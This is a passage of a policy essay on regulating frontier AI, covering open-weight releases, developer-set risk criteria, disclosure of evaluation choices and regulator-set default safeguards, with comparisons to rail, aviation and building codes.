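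When an open-weight model's approval lapses, the developer can stop distributing it, hosting platforms can remove it and defenders can prepare, but existing copies keep working. Monitoring therefore can't make up for a small safety margin at release.

The rail regulation supports asking for more evidence and a more thorough review when a model is open-weight, without setting a stricter risk limit. Under it, a company deciding whether a change is significant enough for the full risk process must consider whether it could monitor and reverse the change. The release of model weights is hard to monitor and reverse.

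### Developers' own criteria and default measures

A common objection to outcome standards is that developers assess their own work. Martino Lena argues that companies still partly define the key terms of the rules the AI Office is enforcing, including what counts as safe.

Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which refused to do the task in some tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task if it had been willing. That is the cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model.

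A common objection to fixed rules is that they go out of date. Martino Lena agrees, and thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target when the technology changes so quickly. The proposed alternative is a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the points at which developers have to make judgements. Each developer would disclose its choice at every point and the principle behind it. The AI Office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers.

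Disclosure would make equivalence claims much easier to review, but it wouldn't by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient limit. The argument that fixed rules go out of date is also much stronger for methods than for limits. A filter design may be obsolete within a year, but a limit on how many serious events a model may add can stay the same for decades.

Aviation and rail authorities let companies choose how to meet a safety standard, but not the standard itself. The FAA lets a manufacturer propose its own design but compares it with the level of safety the rule was meant to provide. A railway company chooses its method, but the criteria for an explicit risk estimate come from legislation or national rules. The EU Code, by contrast, lets developers set their own risk tiers as well as choose most of their safeguards. The objection that developers set their own standard is therefore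 right about the Code's risk tiers, but it isn't a good reason to prescribe every safeguard.

One compromise is to combine a risk limit set by the regulator with a list of default measures. A developer can replace a default if it shows that its alternative is at least as safe. This gives small companies clear instructions, lets inventive ones use other methods, and gives reviewers a concrete baseline for comparison. The EU Code already works roughly like this for security. New Zealand kept its performance-based building code after the leaky-homes crisis, but tightened the published solutions by bringing back treated timber and requiring drainage gaps behind riskier cladding.

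The untreated pine shows that defaults can be wrong too, so each one should have a review date. A developer that adopts the defaults should still have to show that the model as a whole stays within the risk limit. In rail, a company that correctly applies a relevant code of practice doesn't have to analyse the risk any further. That is reasonable for codes with a long record of success, which AI defaults don't have.

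If a single list of defaults consisted mainly of API controls, open-weight developers would have to justify an alternative to almost every measure. Regulators should therefore write separate defaults for each release method and hold them all to the same limit.

For on-premises models, the defaults could include unannounced inspections and signed reports that the filters are running. Defaults are harder to set for open-weight models. Worst-case fine-tuning is a good default test, but it measures the danger without reducing it, and data filtering is still unproven on the largest models. A regulator therefore has no default safeguard to offer developers of highly capable open-weight models, who would have to prove that their own approach works or choose another release method.
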